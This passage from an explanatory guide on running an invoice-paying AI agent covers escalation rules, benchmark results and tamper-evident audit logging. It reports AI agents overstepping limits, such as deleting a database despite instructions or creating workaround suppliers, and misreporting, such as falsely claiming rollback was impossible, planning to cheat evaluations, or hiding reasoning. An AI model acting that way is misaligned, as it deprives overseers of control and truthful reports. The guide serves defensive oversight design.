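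Microsoft recommends practising all this in advance. During a drill, someone can keep a copy of a test token, shut the agent down and keep trying the token on the test system until it is rejected. The time between shutdown and rejection is part of the stopping time the team uses to estimate its exposure.

### Agents whose owner has left

When an employee leaves, the company normally closes her login. An agent that depends on that login may then fail without warning, or keep working for a while on tokens it already has. An agent with its own account keeps running. The developer who created the wholesaler's trial account has left, and the agent still uses it to pay invoices every evening.

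Clinton advises companies to issue and revoke agents' identities in the same system they use for employees. This makes it easier to link agents to employees, but someone still has to record who owns which agent. The wholesaler could add a question about agents and keys to its checklist for departing employees, and compare its list of agent owners with the staff directory every month. Microsoft also recommends regular access reviews and a set procedure for suspending and retiring agents.

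An agent that nobody claims should lose its access even if it seems to be working well. Suspending it before deleting anything is safer, because the account may support something nobody documented, like the monthly report. If a team complains, it can take over the agent and choose an owner, who should test the agent's permissions again before switching it back on.

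## What the agent does when it is unsure

Even with a narrow credential, the invoice agent has to decide what to do when an invoice doesn't match its order. It can guess the most likely reading and carry on. It can ask a person and hold the invoice until they answer. It can stop work on the invoice and report it as unprocessed. Or it can work around the problem by trying to reach the same goal another way, as PocketOS's agent did when its credentials didn't match.

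Which of these the wholesaler wants depends on why the agent is unsure. In this table, bold marks the preferred response.

| Situation | Guess | Ask | Stop | Work around |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Ambiguous request:** "pay the packaging supplier early", and there are two | Pays both early | **Asks which one** | Pays neither early and reports it | Searches old emails for a hint |
| **Missing information:** an invoice has no order number | Picks the order with the closest total | **Asks the buyer for the number** | Leaves the invoice unpaid and reports it | Creates an order to fit the invoice |
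| **Conflicting instructions:** "pay promptly" and "query anything odd", with a price 4% too high | Pays in full | **Asks whether to accept the price** | Holds the invoice and reports it | Pays the ordered price only |
| **Failed tool:** a payment request times out | Assumes it failed and sends it again | Asks a clerk to send the payment | **Sends nothing more and reports the timeout** | Pays through another system |
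| **Plausible but wrong data:** a ten-year-old supplier has no payment history | Believes it and pays a resent invoice | Asks the supplier what it has received | **Holds the invoice and reports the tool** | Reconstructs the history from emails |
| **Blocked action:** the system refuses a change of bank account | Assumes a glitch and retries | Asks a clerk to make the change | **Leaves the record alone and reports the refusal** | Creates a new supplier with the new account |
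| **Growing task:** a subscription that the agent relies on is about to lapse | Assumes that renewal is part of its job | **Asks whether the company wants to renew** | Reports the date and does nothing more | Signs up for a rival's free trial |

The agent should ask when a person has the missing fact or the right to decide. It should stop when a system has failed or refused a request, because another attempt could do damage before anyone has looked at the cause. Wrong data is the hardest case, since the agent may have no sign that it should be unsure. For example, if an established supplier's payment history wrongly appears empty, it looks exactly like a new supplier's.

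### The subscription nobody agreed to renew

The last row is OpenAI's example of the document-signing subscription, which compares how an employee, a conventional program and an agent would handle a renewal. The employee recognises a new commitment and refers it to someone else. The program stops because none of its rules cover renewals. The agent may infer that renewing serves its task and try to pay.

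Suppose the renewal costs £1,800. That is far below the wholesaler's £25,000 limit, the vendor is on the clerks' list of approved payees, and its bank account hasn't changed. The payment would pass every check described so far, because those checks cover only the amount and the recipient, not whether the company owes the money. An ordinary invoice settles a debt that somebody has already agreed to, but this payment would create a new one, under a contract that might run for three years.

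Lowering the limit wouldn't help, because a £10 renewal is also a contract and a £10 limit would stop nearly every genuine invoice. OpenAI proposes restricting the agent's authority to the task and requiring separate approval for any new commitment. The wholesaler could have the accounting system release money only against an approved purchase order. This works as long as the agent can't approve orders itself, but it could do so with the purchasing key left in that old log.

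### When a question is worth its cost

For a single decision, the agent should ask when

probability of error × loss if wrong > cost of asking

The cost of asking includes the clerk's time and any harm from the delay. The rule assumes that the answer will prevent the error. With illustrative figures, it gives opposite results for these two decisions:

| | Filing an invoice under a department | Paying £14,000 to a changed bank account |
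|---|---|---|
| Can the company reverse it? | Yes, in a few minutes | Probably not |
| Probability of error | 10% | 1% |
| Loss if wrong | £20 | £14,000 |
| Expected loss | £2 | £140 |
| Cost of asking | £5 | £5 |
| Result | Go ahead | Ask |
| Asking pays above an error rate of | 25% | 0.036%, or 1 in 2,800 |

The agent has to supply the probability, so the rule depends on how well calibrated the agent's confidence is. Good calibration means that about 1 per cent of the decisions it rates as 1 per cent likely to be wrong turn out to be wrong. Suppose it rates the £14,000 payment as 0.01 per cent likely to be wrong when the true figure is 1 per cent. It calculates an expected loss of £1.40 and pays without asking, although the true expected loss is £140 per payment. Such a mistake hardly matters for the filing decision. If the true chance of an error there is 40 per cent instead of 10, guessing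 costs £8 on average, while asking costs £5.

The wholesaler also could not check the agent's calibration for changed accounts. To be reasonably sure that the error rate is below 1 in 2,800, it would need about 8,400 payments to changed accounts without a mistake. At three a month, that would take more than two centuries. Fraudsters also try to make false accounts look genuine, so the agent may be most confident when it is wrong. Irreversible actions therefore need a fixed rule, such as "a clerk confirms every changed account", that applies however confident the agent is.

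There is some evidence that agents don't take the size of the loss into account. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gave 17 models tasks that they should have refused or queried. The models held back on 58.5 per cent of tasks that would change something and 61.8 per cent of tasks that only asked for information. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026), a study of vague instructions for running software systems, found that agents were only slightly less likely to act when there were signs of a large blast radius. *AgentAbstain* scored the models' actions, not their confidence, so its results are only indirect evidence about calibration.

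### How often agents ask

*AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses 48 computer tasks, each with a complete version and six incomplete ones in which the goal, the context or the constraints are ambiguous or missing. Five models (DeepSeek V4 Flash and V4 Pro, GPT-5.6 Luna and Sol, and GLM-5.3) ran every version three times in each of four harnesses, for a total of 20,160 runs. A run succeeded if the agent finished the task and kept to the original constraints, even if it hadn't been told them.

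With complete instructions, the agents succeeded in 76.5 per cent of runs. When the goal was missing, they succeeded in 12.5 per cent, mostly because they didn't finish. More worryingly, when constraints were missing, the agents finished 77.5 per cent of the tasks, slightly more than with full instructions, but broke a constraint in every one they finished.

The agents seldom asked for clarification when their instructions were incomplete. On average, they asked in between 8.5 and 10.7 per cent of these runs in three of the harnesses (Codex, NanoBot and OpenClaw), and in 26.6 per cent in the fourth, NullClaw. The harness affected the rate more than the model did. Nobody answered the questions, so Huang and colleagues estimated the benefit of asking by substituting results from the same system when it had full instructions. By this estimate, success rose from 12.5 to 36.6 per cent when goals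 were missing, but only from zero to 3.2 per cent when constraints were missing, because the agents rarely asked about constraints.

*Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) tested three models on underspecified office tasks, with 100 sessions per model and a tool for asking the user questions. GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52 per cent of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23 per cent and Gemini 3 Flash in none. In the sessions where they asked, GPT-5.2's first question came on average 43 per cent of the way through its actions, and Sonnet's came 50 per cent of the way through. An agent handling invoices may already have sent the payment by that point.

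Liu and colleagues measured both kinds of mistake using 263 pairs of tasks. In each pair, one version was sound and the other had a single flaw that should make the agent refuse or ask. A model got credit for a pair only if it handled both versions correctly, so one that always asked would score zero. The two best models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7, scored 59.5 and 59.4 per cent. Models did worst when pieces of evidence conflicted, averaging 28 per cent, and best when they lacked a necessary tool, averaging 67 per cent. Some failed because they acted too early. For example, seven models cancelled a flight before noticing that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released newer models, which may do better.

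### When a tool returns the wrong answer

Shah and Kathrotia call silent tool failures the hardest case in multi-agent systems, because agents trust plausible output that arrives without an error code. They base this on ToolMaze, a test with 270 simulated tools and 400 tasks from *When Tools Fail* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2026). Each task ran without a fault and with each of four kinds of fault. In the faulty runs, a tool returned either an error message or well-formed but wrong data, such as a negative stock count, and did so either once or on every call.

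They tested GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.1, MiniMax M2.7 and three Qwen models. An agent recovered if it retried successfully, found another route, or gave up when the task had become impossible. These are the average recovery rates when the prompt warned the models that tools might fail:

| | Fault on the first call only | Fault on every call |
|---|---|---|
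| Error message | 81% | 38% |
| Wrong data | 28% | 18% |

The warning helped some models a great deal. When the first call returned wrong data, the warning raised Gemini's share of completed tasks from 6.75 to 43.25 per cent and Sonnet's from 5.75 to 27.75 per cent. Both still fell well short of the 71 and 77 per cent they reached without a fault. A larger model may not solve the problem. Among the six open-weight models, a tenfold increase in size was associated with a gain of 17.9 points on ordinary tasks but only 4.9 points in recovery. Zhu and colleagues generated the tasks automatically and planted every fault, so their figures don't measure how often real tools go wrong in this way.

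A check in the harness doesn't depend on the model noticing a fault. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) tests a method that checks again and then warns, including on a version of ToolMaze in which the fault lasts for two calls. Checking again doesn't help if the fault persists, so the wholesaler also needs checks based on what it already knows. For example, the harness could hold any invoice from a long-standing supplier whose payment history comes back empty.

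### Doing more than the task

*Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents take extra, unauthorised actions during harmless tasks. In one task, the user asks the agent to tidy a folder that contains some rubbish and an old file with the only copy of the company's production credentials. A careful agent would delete the rubbish and ask about the rest, but Claude Code, running Sonnet 4.6, deleted everything.

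The tests covered 500 scenarios and six underlying models in about 7,500 runs. Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI exceeded their authority in 5.4 to 27.7 per cent of runs, depending on the product and model. OpenHands, which asks before continuing, exceeded its authority in 0.2 to 4.5 per cent. Sonnet 4.6 alone ranged from 1.1 to 27.7 per cent across products, so a company can't predict how an agent will behave from its model's reputation for caution alone. The permission gates were off in these tests, so a company that leaves them on should see lower rates.

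Claude Code also overstepped less often when the prompt spelled out what the user had authorised. In one set of paired scenarios, adding that statement cut the rate from 17.1 per cent to zero. This gives the wholesaler a reason to state the task's boundaries, though it can't list every extra action an agent might attempt.

*Coding Agents Are Guessing* reports much higher rates. In its tests of Claude Code, Codex and OpenCode on 69 families of tasks, between 55.8 and 67.8 per cent of runs crossed at least one boundary. The task instructions were deliberately vague and the settings were modelled on documented incidents and software flaws, so the figures describe difficult cases rather than everyday work.

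### Testing the agent at hand

None of these rates tells the wholesaler what its own agent will do. It can find out by taking invoices that the agent handles correctly and changing one thing in each. *LHAW* (2026) does this for long tasks by removing information from complete instructions, giving the agent a tool for asking, and recording how often it asks and how much each question improves the result. For the invoice agent, the team could:

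- delete the order number from an invoice;
- make the payment tool time out after it has accepted the payment, or return an empty payment history;
- refuse a change of bank account while leaving the tool for creating suppliers within reach.

The team also keeps the unchanged invoices in the test, as Liu and colleagues did with their pairs. Otherwise an agent that queries every invoice would get full marks. The prompt should match the one in production, because a reminder added for the test could hide the behaviour the team is testing for.

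Every run uses the test copy of the accounting system. For each one, someone records whether the agent asked, stopped, guessed or worked around the obstacle, checking the tool log as well as the agent's final message because the two can disagree. In 17.8 per cent of the runs where Liu's models should have held back, they took no action but didn't report a problem. At the wholesaler, that would mean an unpaid invoice that nobody knows about. In another 2.6 per cent, the model acted but reported that it hadn't.

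One run per scenario isn't enough, because the same agent can behave differently each time. In AM-Bench, agents in the Codex harness succeeded at least once in three attempts on 36.1 per cent of the incomplete tasks, but all three times on only 9.7 per cent.

### What a clean result leaves open

Suppose the agent stops correctly in all 30 runs of a scenario. If its true failure rate were 10 per cent, the chance of this result would be 0.9 to the power of 30, or about 4 per cent. If the true rate were 5 per cent, the chance would be about one in five.

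The usual way to state what remains open is to find the failure rate that would produce a clean result only 5 per cent of the time. For *n* runs, it is

1 − 0.05^(1/n)

or roughly 3 divided by *n*.

| Runs without a failure | Failure rate still compatible with the result |
|---|---|
| 10 | Up to 26% |
| 30 | Up to 9.5% |
| 100 | Up to 3.0% |
| 300 | Up to 1.0% |

A single failure in 30 runs raises the upper figure to about 15 per cent. Suppose 12 of the 600 invoices the agent handles each month lack an order number. Even after 30 runs without a failure, the wholesaler can't rule out about one wrong guess a month. That may be tolerable for a £200 invoice, but for a changed bank account it is another reason to prefer a fixed rule to a good test score.

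The calculation treats the runs as independent samples of what the agent will face. Thirty runs on the same invoice show how consistently the agent handles that invoice, but provide little evidence of how it would handle one with a different layout. The team would learn more from 30 different invoices with the same kind of gap, plus repeated runs on any that caused trouble. It should restart the count whenever the model, prompt or harness changes.

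### Generating scenarios automatically

Writing hundreds of scenarios by hand is slow, so *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (Jia, Tong and colleagues, 2026) automated most of the work. The paper divided agent failures into 16 types, and experts wrote seven complete scenarios for each. A language model then drafted 100 more per type, and automatic scoring with some human checks reduced these to 60. Together with the expert-written scenarios, this made 1,072.

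In each test, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 plays a user who pressures the agent for up to four turns, and simulated tools record what the agent does. GPT-5.4 is also the main judge of the whole exchange. In one scenario, a summary states that a building has passed its inspections, but the source records show that a fire-safety inspection is still pending. The agent read those records and still finalised the permit when the user insisted.

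On average, the 12 models behaved unsafely in 47.1 per cent of tests. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5 stayed below 10 per cent, while Llama 3.3 70B exceeded 80 per cent. Explicit warnings about authority and safety made most models behave unsafely less often, but helped less when the problem came from misleading context or a long task.

Jia and colleagues concede that their simulation can't fully reproduce ambiguous surroundings, unreliable tools or the conflict between finishing a job and staying safe. These conditions matter most for a test of uncertainty. GPT-5.4 expanded the scenarios, built the tools, played the user and acted as judge, so any blind spot it has could affect every stage. Three other models checked its judgements, and their rates of agreement with it were mostly above 85 per cent, although models can share blind spots.

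The wholesaler could use the method without the simulation. Its clerks would write seven awkward invoices from memory, a model would produce variations, and a clerk would throw out the impossible ones. The real agent would then process the rest in the test system. The system would record any payment the agent sent, so this test wouldn't need a model as judge.

### The case against asking too often

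If the agent asked about all 30 of the day's invoices, at £5 per question, the questions would cost £150 and the clerks might as well process the invoices themselves. A clerk who gets 30 questions a day and answers yes to nearly all of them will probably stop reading them, including the one about the changed bank account.

Telling the agent to ask when unsure may not produce good questions. In *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, Li, Wu and Meng (2026) found that models prompted this way either asked about every query or asked questions too vague to recover the missing information. They tested questions about tables and texts, not agents with tools. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) describes the same problem in agents, which tend to ask generic, safe questions that reveal little.

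These are partly objections to bad questions, and training can make the questions better. Li and colleagues rewarded a small model for questions whose answers made the correct result more likely, and separately for asking only when a query was ambiguous. Their model beat the strongest rival method they tried, which used a larger model. *Asking What Matters* (2026) uses 700 underspecified software tasks to find which missing information most affects success, and examines whether users can answer the questions. A clerk, for example, can say which supplier she meant but may not know why a payment request timed out.

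A company that buys its agent can't retrain it, but it can reduce the number of questions the agent asks and the cost of each. The agent should look up whatever it can before asking, starting with the payment history. It can hold one invoice while it processes the others, and send the day's questions together at four o'clock, each with the relevant documents and a proposed answer. If that cuts the cost of a question from £5 to £1, it makes sense to ask more often, because asking about the £20 filing decision becomes worthwhile at an error rate of 5 per cent instead of 25.

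The fixed rule for irreversible actions adds little work for the clerks because those actions are rare. Confirming three changed accounts a month costs £15.

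## Whether the record can be trusted

If a clerk asks the invoice agent why it paid the wrong account, its model generates an explanation from whatever text is then in its context. The explanation may be correct, but it may also leave out the real cause or give a plausible one that played no part. The "confession" that PocketOS's founder got from his agent was an explanation of this kind.

An agent can be just as wrong about facts that somebody could look up. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, who founded the software community SaaStr, was trying out Replit, a service whose agent writes and runs code. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database, faked data, told fibs* (2025) reports his account. Lemkin said the agent deleted a database although he had told it not to change any code without permission, then told him that it had destroyed every version of the database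 and that a rollback was impossible. In a later post, which LatestLY reproduces, he wrote: "It turns out Replit was wrong, and the rollback did work."

Accounts agree that Lemkin recovered the data but differ on how. Fortune (2025) describes him doing it manually. Lemkin suspected that the agent had either made up its answer or not known about the recovery options. The right answer was in Replit's quick-start guide, which, as The Stack points out, described a rollback that also reverses database changes. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1152*, the agent's false answer delayed the recovery, and the agent had also reportedly produced fake data and invented test results.

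The claim also appears in other people's records. An AI-generated summary in the OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025) refers to "permanent data loss". California Insider's *AI Coding Platform Deletes Entire Company Database, Then Denies It* states that Lemkin couldn't roll back the changes, then soon afterwards reports that Replit's chief executive said the company had backups. A team that bases its imagined failure on a public case should check where the facts came from, because the original source may be the agent.

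### What an audit has to establish

Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) begin *Auditable Agents* with an agent that emails information it shouldn't have disclosed. The next day, somebody has to find out what happened, whether it broke a rule and who was responsible. They argue that an audit can answer these questions only if the record has five properties, and they define two measures for each.

| Property | Question | Measures |
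|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | What happened? | **Coverage:** share of relevant actions that appear in the record. **Fidelity:** average share of the necessary fields present for each recorded action |
| Lifecycle coverage | In what context? | **Phase coverage:** share of phases, such as retries and approvals, that the record shows. **Gap burden:** total length of the missing phases |
| Policy checkability | Did it follow the rules? | **Decidability:** share of rules that the record can settle. **Detection latency:** time from a violation until the record can reveal it |
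| Responsibility attribution | Who was responsible? | **Completeness:** share of actions with a full chain back to whoever started them. **Depth:** average length of the chain recovered |
| Evidence integrity | Can anyone trust the evidence? | **Strength:** a level from 0 to 3. **Verification cost:** time needed to check the whole record |

Lifecycle coverage is the least obvious of these. Suppose the record shows that the agent read customer data and sent the email, but not that a policy check blocked the first version, the agent reworded it and a person approved the second. Without those phases, an auditor can't tell a routine email from an attempt to get round the policy. Gap burden is measured separately because a record that shows nine phases out of ten could be missing one step or a thousand. The auditor also can't tell whether a missing phase never happened or wasn't recorded, so the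 harness may need to log when each phase starts and ends.

Nian and colleagues define an agent's run as auditable if it meets thresholds the company sets for seven of the ten measures. The other three (detection latency, chain depth and verification cost) describe how slow or laborious an audit would be. Nian and colleagues don't say how to set the thresholds, so a finance team has to work them out from the rules it needs to check.

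### Ten payments and eight entries

Suppose the bank statement shows that the invoice agent made ten payments above £25,000 last month, each of which needed a person's approval. The agent's log contains only eight of them. The team decides that to reconstruct a payment it needs the invoice number, the amount, the receiving account, the bank's response and the approver's name. Five of the eight entries are complete, and three lack the approver's name.

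coverage = 8 ÷ 10 = 80%

fidelity = (5 × 5/5 + 3 × 4/5) ÷ 8 = 92.5%

attribution completeness = 5 ÷ 10 = 50%

The team can trace only half the payments to the person who approved them. A manager who saw only the fidelity figure would think the record was better than that, because the figure excludes the two missing payments and counts the approver as just one of five fields.

For three of the logged payments, an auditor can't tell whether the approver followed the rule "nobody may approve a payment to an account whose details they entered". Nian and colleagues call such a rule undecidable. They prove that an auditor can't use the record to decide whether a rule was followed if a field the rule depends on is missing from every entry that could have supplied it, because the decision needs every required field. Logging more events wouldn't help if those entries also lacked the approver's name.

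The team should apply this test to each payment separately. An approver's name on one payment means the field isn't absent from the month's log, but it doesn't show who approved the other payments. A partial record can still prove a violation, since one bad payment among the five complete entries would be enough, but it can't prove that all ten payments complied.

The two unlogged payments are a bigger problem than the three blank fields, because an auditor can see a blank field but can't tell from the log's eight entries that two more are missing. With only the log, the auditor might conclude that a supplier's daily total stayed within its limit when one of the missing payments had taken it over. The wholesaler found the gap because the bank keeps its own list of payments. To measure coverage, a team needs a count from a source other than the agent's log.

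Research logs have similar gaps. Shah and Kathrotia cite a study that replayed existing agent logs through a rule-checking program. The logs rarely contained approvals and never contained timestamps. Because this information was missing, the program flagged 29.3 per cent of harmless runs.

### How a hash chain exposes a change

All of this assumes that nobody has altered the log. Nian and colleagues grade its protection in four levels:

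- **Level 0:** anyone with access can change an entry unnoticed.
- **Level 1, append-only:** the store prevents anyone from deleting or reordering entries, but no cryptographic link ties them together.
- **Level 2, hash-chained:** each entry carries a hash that ties it to the one before.
- **Level 3, signed:** a digital signature on each entry or batch lets an outsider verify it without relying on the system that produced it.

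In a hash chain, every entry includes the hash of the whole previous entry:

prevᵢ = H(eᵢ₋₁)

Here eᵢ₋₁ is the previous entry, H is the hash function and prevᵢ is the value that entry *i* stores. Because each entry contains the hash of the one before it, the latest hash depends on the entire history. The hashes in this example are invented and much shorter than real ones.

| Entry | Content | Stored hash of previous entry | Hash of this entry |
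|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 09:02, read an email from the packaging supplier | 0000 | 7c1e |
| 2 | 09:03, changed the supplier's account to one ending 4417 | 7c1e | b29d |
| 3 | 18:00, sent £13,900 to the account ending 4417 | b29d | 03fa |

Suppose someone changes "4417" in entry 2 to the supplier's real account number. An auditor who recalculates the hash of entry 2 gets 58c4. Entry 3 still stores b29d, so the two don't match and the auditor knows somebody has altered the log.

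Anyone who controls the whole log can get round this by replacing b29d with 58c4 in entry 3 and recalculating the hash of every later entry. The new chain will pass every check. A signature doesn't help if the signing key is on the same machine, because they can sign the new version too. Signing an old log also can't show that nobody changed it before it was signed.

The wholesaler can send the log's latest hash to its external accountant each evening. If someone later rewrites that day's entries, the log's final hash for the day will no longer match the accountant's copy. An intruder who rewrites them before the hash is sent will still go undetected, so the interval between hashes determines how much of the log can be rewritten without detection.

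### Testing the protection

In *Agent Flight Recorder*, Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) measured what each layer of protection adds by tampering with a log of 10,000 synthetic events at ten positions, including the last two. Shah and Kathrotia cite their results. The second layer seals every hundred events with a Merkle tree, which combines many hashes into one. The third publishes a hash for each batch on a public blockchain.

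| Tampering | Hash chain | With sealed batches | With published hashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editing an entry | 90% detected | 100% | 100% |
| Deleting an entry | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Reordering entries | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Showing different histories to different people | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The 90 per cent figures mean that the chain caught tampering at nine positions out of ten. It missed tampering with the final entry because no later entry stored that entry's hash. A log without a chain detected nothing, and none of the versions raised a false alarm. These are single runs on artificial data, but the results follow from how the structures work and would probably hold elsewhere.

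Few companies need the blockchain. Bindschaedler and colleagues consider a hash chain on write-once storage sufficient for internal audits. Publishing hashes is worthwhile when two organisations might have a dispute and haven't agreed in advance on a neutral party to hold the evidence.

They say explicitly that even their full system doesn't guarantee a complete log, because it protects only the events that reach the recorder. If the invoice agent found the purchasing key in that old log and used it from a command line, the approval of an order might never pass through the recorder, and the chain would still verify. The chain also can't establish that entries written after an intruder has taken over the machine are true, since the intruder can record false events in the proper form.

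### Keeping the log out of the agent's reach

An agent that can run commands on the machine where its log is stored can delete the log, perhaps because of an injected instruction or while tidying a folder. Shah and Kathrotia add that rewinding a conversation cuts off part of its history, so the conversation can't also serve as the audit record. They have the harness write each entry to a separate store that the agent can't modify.

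Write protection doesn't stop an outsider's text from entering the log as content. In an experiment that Shah and Kathrotia cite, one planted line caused a simple check of content's origin to miss most of the runs it would otherwise have flagged, because the check trusted a statement of origin inside the tool's output. The remedy was for the harness to tie each result to the tool call that produced it. Shah and Kathrotia leave two other attacks unsolved, in which an attacker floods the harness with events or steers the agent onto a route that nobody logs.

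They also assume that the people who run the store won't rewrite it. The wholesaler shouldn't rely on that assumption for payments, so the administrator who manages the agent shouldn't have permission to delete its log. To test the arrangement, someone signs in as the agent and tries to edit an old entry, delete one and switch the logging off.

### How practical auditing is

Nian and colleagues support their argument with three studies, all using tools they built. In the first, their scanner, Agent Audit, reported 617 security findings in six open-source agent projects, including OpenHands and SWE-agent. It rated 269 as critical, and 64 per cent of all findings concerned tools that accept unchecked input from the model. They reason that projects with such basic weaknesses are unlikely to produce trustworthy records. That is plausible, but the scanner didn't measure the records. Its accuracy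 is also uncertain, because it raised false alarms on Langflow in Lv and colleagues' tests. When Nian's team scanned the agent OpenClaw, their automatic sorting classed 615 of 680 raw findings as likely false positives.

The second study shows that recording needn't slow an agent down much. A program called Aegis intercepts each tool call before it runs and checks it against policy. It then allows the call, blocks it or holds it for a person to review, and writes a signed, hash-chained record. Across 1,000 consecutive calls, this added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call, while a model typically takes 1 to 30 seconds to respond. Aegis blocked all 48 attacks that the researchers chose and wrongly stopped 1.2 per cent of 500 harmless calls. Its records identify the program that made a call but not the full chain of agents and people behind it.

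In the third study, Nian and colleagues examined what an auditor can recover when the logs are gone. They had each agent's model leave a faint statistical pattern in its choice of words, which an auditor with the right key can detect later. In groups of four to six agents, this method attributed 82 to 87 per cent of tokens (words or parts of words) to the agent that wrote them. In a harder test, with every agent identifier removed, it attributed between 21.5 and 24.5 per cent, compared with at most 4.2 per cent for other methods. Somebody has to set up the pattern before the incident, and it identifies which agent wrote a text, but not which account received a payment. The researchers don't regard it as a substitute for logging, and they haven't yet carried out a complete audit of a deployed agent.

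### What to record

Ezell et al. and OpenAI have both listed what to keep in the record. Ezell et al.'s list is meant to let investigators find the cause of an incident and, if necessary, rerun the incident, while OpenAI's is meant to let security staff see who authorised an action and what it changed.

| Record | Ezell and colleagues | OpenAI's minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Who asked | Anonymised user and session identifiers | The person or system that started the task, the agent and the task |
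| What the agent read | All inputs, including web pages and tool results | Relevant context, with sensitive content minimised or redacted |
| What it did | All outputs and attempted tool calls, with errors | The tool action and its destination |
| Who or what allowed it | Outputs of filters and guardrails | Required approvals and enforcement decisions |
| What changed | The tool's state before, during and after | The result and its material effect |
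| Software | Model and tool versions, settings and change logs | Not listed |
| Model's written reasoning | Kept | Not listed |
| Link to other security records | Not listed | Required |

Neither list is enough for the wholesaler. It could use the records in OpenAI's minimum to show that a payment was unauthorised, but might be unable to tell whether last week's change to the instructions caused it. If it kept only what Ezell's list includes, it could reconstruct everything the model saw but still not know who approved the payment. Keeping the approvals from OpenAI's list and the software versions from Ezell's would add little to the record, because both are short entries.

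Shah and Kathrotia compared logs of tool calls alone with fuller records that tracked content as it moved between the model, its memory and its tools. They used 120 normal tasks and 120 with planted faults, such as an approval that the agent used twice or a summary that dropped a user's instruction. The fuller records caught 98.3 per cent of the faults and raised no false alarms, while the tool-call logs caught 16.7 per cent. When the researchers removed the links showing which earlier content each step had used, the share of faults they could trace to the right step fell from 98.3 to 48.3 per cent. The planted faults were the kinds that their system was designed to record, so it would probably do less well on real incidents.

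How the log stores this information also affects how easily a reviewer can find it. When Bindschaedler's team searched a plain-text log for the safety check on one destructive command, they got 79 matches, and only one was correct. A query on a dedicated field returned only that entry.

### Full logs and private data

A complete log of the invoice agent would contain suppliers' bank details, agreed prices, employees' names and any password a clerk had typed into a conversation. Anyone who broke into the log could steal everything the agent had read over several months. Nian and colleagues acknowledge that detailed records can conflict with data-protection law, which requires companies to limit the personal data they keep, but don't offer a solution.

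Ezell's team recommends putting redacted logs in the incident report and keeping the full versions for investigators who ask. The full logs would be stored for a fixed period, which would be extended when an investigation begins and would be longer for agents that help with financial decisions. In 2025 the team reported that Anthropic's default retention period was 30 days, with up to two years for detected violations of its usage policies. Thirty days would be too short for the wholesaler, because a supplier with 60-day payment terms might not ask about a missing payment until after the log was deleted. Some customers have agreements under which the model provider stores nothing, so they would have only their own records to investigate.

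OpenAI suggests preserving references and details of decisions, but as little of the content itself as possible. For a payment, the log could hold the invoice number, a hash of the document and the result of each check, while the document stays in the accounting system under that system's access rules. This works only if nobody deletes or replaces the document. An auditor could use the hash to detect a replacement but not to recover the original.

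A hash can also reveal what it was meant to hide. A UK bank account number has eight digits, so someone with a list of hashed numbers could hash all 100 million possibilities and look for matches. For identifiers, Shah and Kathrotia recommend keyed hashes, which nobody can reproduce without the secret key.

Bindschaedler and colleagues encrypt the contents of each event with its own key and keep them separate from the hash chain. An auditor investigating three events out of a thousand gets only three keys. If the company has to erase someone's data, it can destroy the keys to that data without breaking the chain. But the event keys are derived from a key for the whole batch, so the company also has to destroy or replace the batch key. Anyone who obtains the batch key can read every event in the batch. Bindschaedler and colleagues leave open whether destroying keys counts as erasure under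 European law.

### What written reasoning can show

Many models write out their reasoning before they act. This text is better evidence than a later explanation because the model produced it before anyone knew the action would matter. Ezell's team mentions an OpenAI agent that planned in its reasoning to cheat an evaluation by skipping the tests on its code. Without that reasoning, the action might have looked like a mistake.

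If the invoice agent's reasoning includes "the account has changed, but the supplier is long-standing", an investigator knows that the agent detected the change and can look at why no control stopped the payment. If the reasoning never mentions the change, the investigator learns much less, because written reasoning doesn't always reflect how an agent reached its decision. Training can make the reasoning less reliable. Ezell and colleagues cite research in which penalising a model for reasoning about cheating led it to hide the behaviour.

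The reasoning may also contain false statements of fact. An investigator can check a statement such as "I checked the payment history and found no duplicate" against the tool log, and the wholesaler's logs show that the agent had never opened the payment history. Investigators should use the reasoning to decide what to look up, and take the facts from the harness and the affected systems.

Bindschaedler's team leaves reasoning out of its records because the format varies between providers and versions, the text can contain private information, and a provider's contract may forbid customers to log it. The team records the action the model proposed and the action that ran. If its contract allows, the wholesaler could keep the reasoning for a shorter time than the rest of the record and never use it to determine who approved a payment.

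### Giving an outsider the logs

The team can find out whether its record is good enough by asking someone to use it. It chooses one finished task, preferably an awkward one, such as a payment to a supplier whose bank account had recently changed. Someone from another department gets the logs for that day and nothing else. They can't question the developer, the clerks or the agent, and they have two hours to answer these questions:

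- Who or what started the task, and under whose authority?
- What did the agent read, and which document supplied the bank account number?
- Which model, instructions and tools was it using?
- What did it attempt, and which attempts did a control block?
- Who approved the payment, when, and what did the approval request show them?
- What changed, and in which systems?

The outsider has to cite a log entry for each answer and mark anything they had to guess. An outsider does this because the developer would fill gaps from memory without noticing. Bindschaedler and colleagues report a similar weakness in their own tests, since they wrote both the failures and the searches for them.

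The team then compares the answers with the bank statement, the original email and the accounting system's change history. A blank answer usually means a missing field, which someone can add by an agreed date. A confident wrong answer is more serious, because investigators might not have questioned it in a real incident.

Two additions make the rehearsal harder. Before handing over the logs, a colleague changes an account number in one entry of the copy and deletes the last entry, to see whether the outsider's checks catch both. Someone also uses the agent's credential in the test system to edit a supplier's phone number without going through the harness. The agent's log probably won't show this edit, so the outsider should get the accounting system's log and try to work out who made it.

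## Who decides, who is told and who answers for it

The wholesaler's log can show who approved a payment only if approving it was somebody's job. Often that job belongs to "the finance team" or to whoever opens the message first. A review should replace these vague assignments with five named people, each with a phone number and a deputy.

| Role | What the person does | At the wholesaler | If it's a shared mailbox, or nobody is awake |
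|---|---|---|---|
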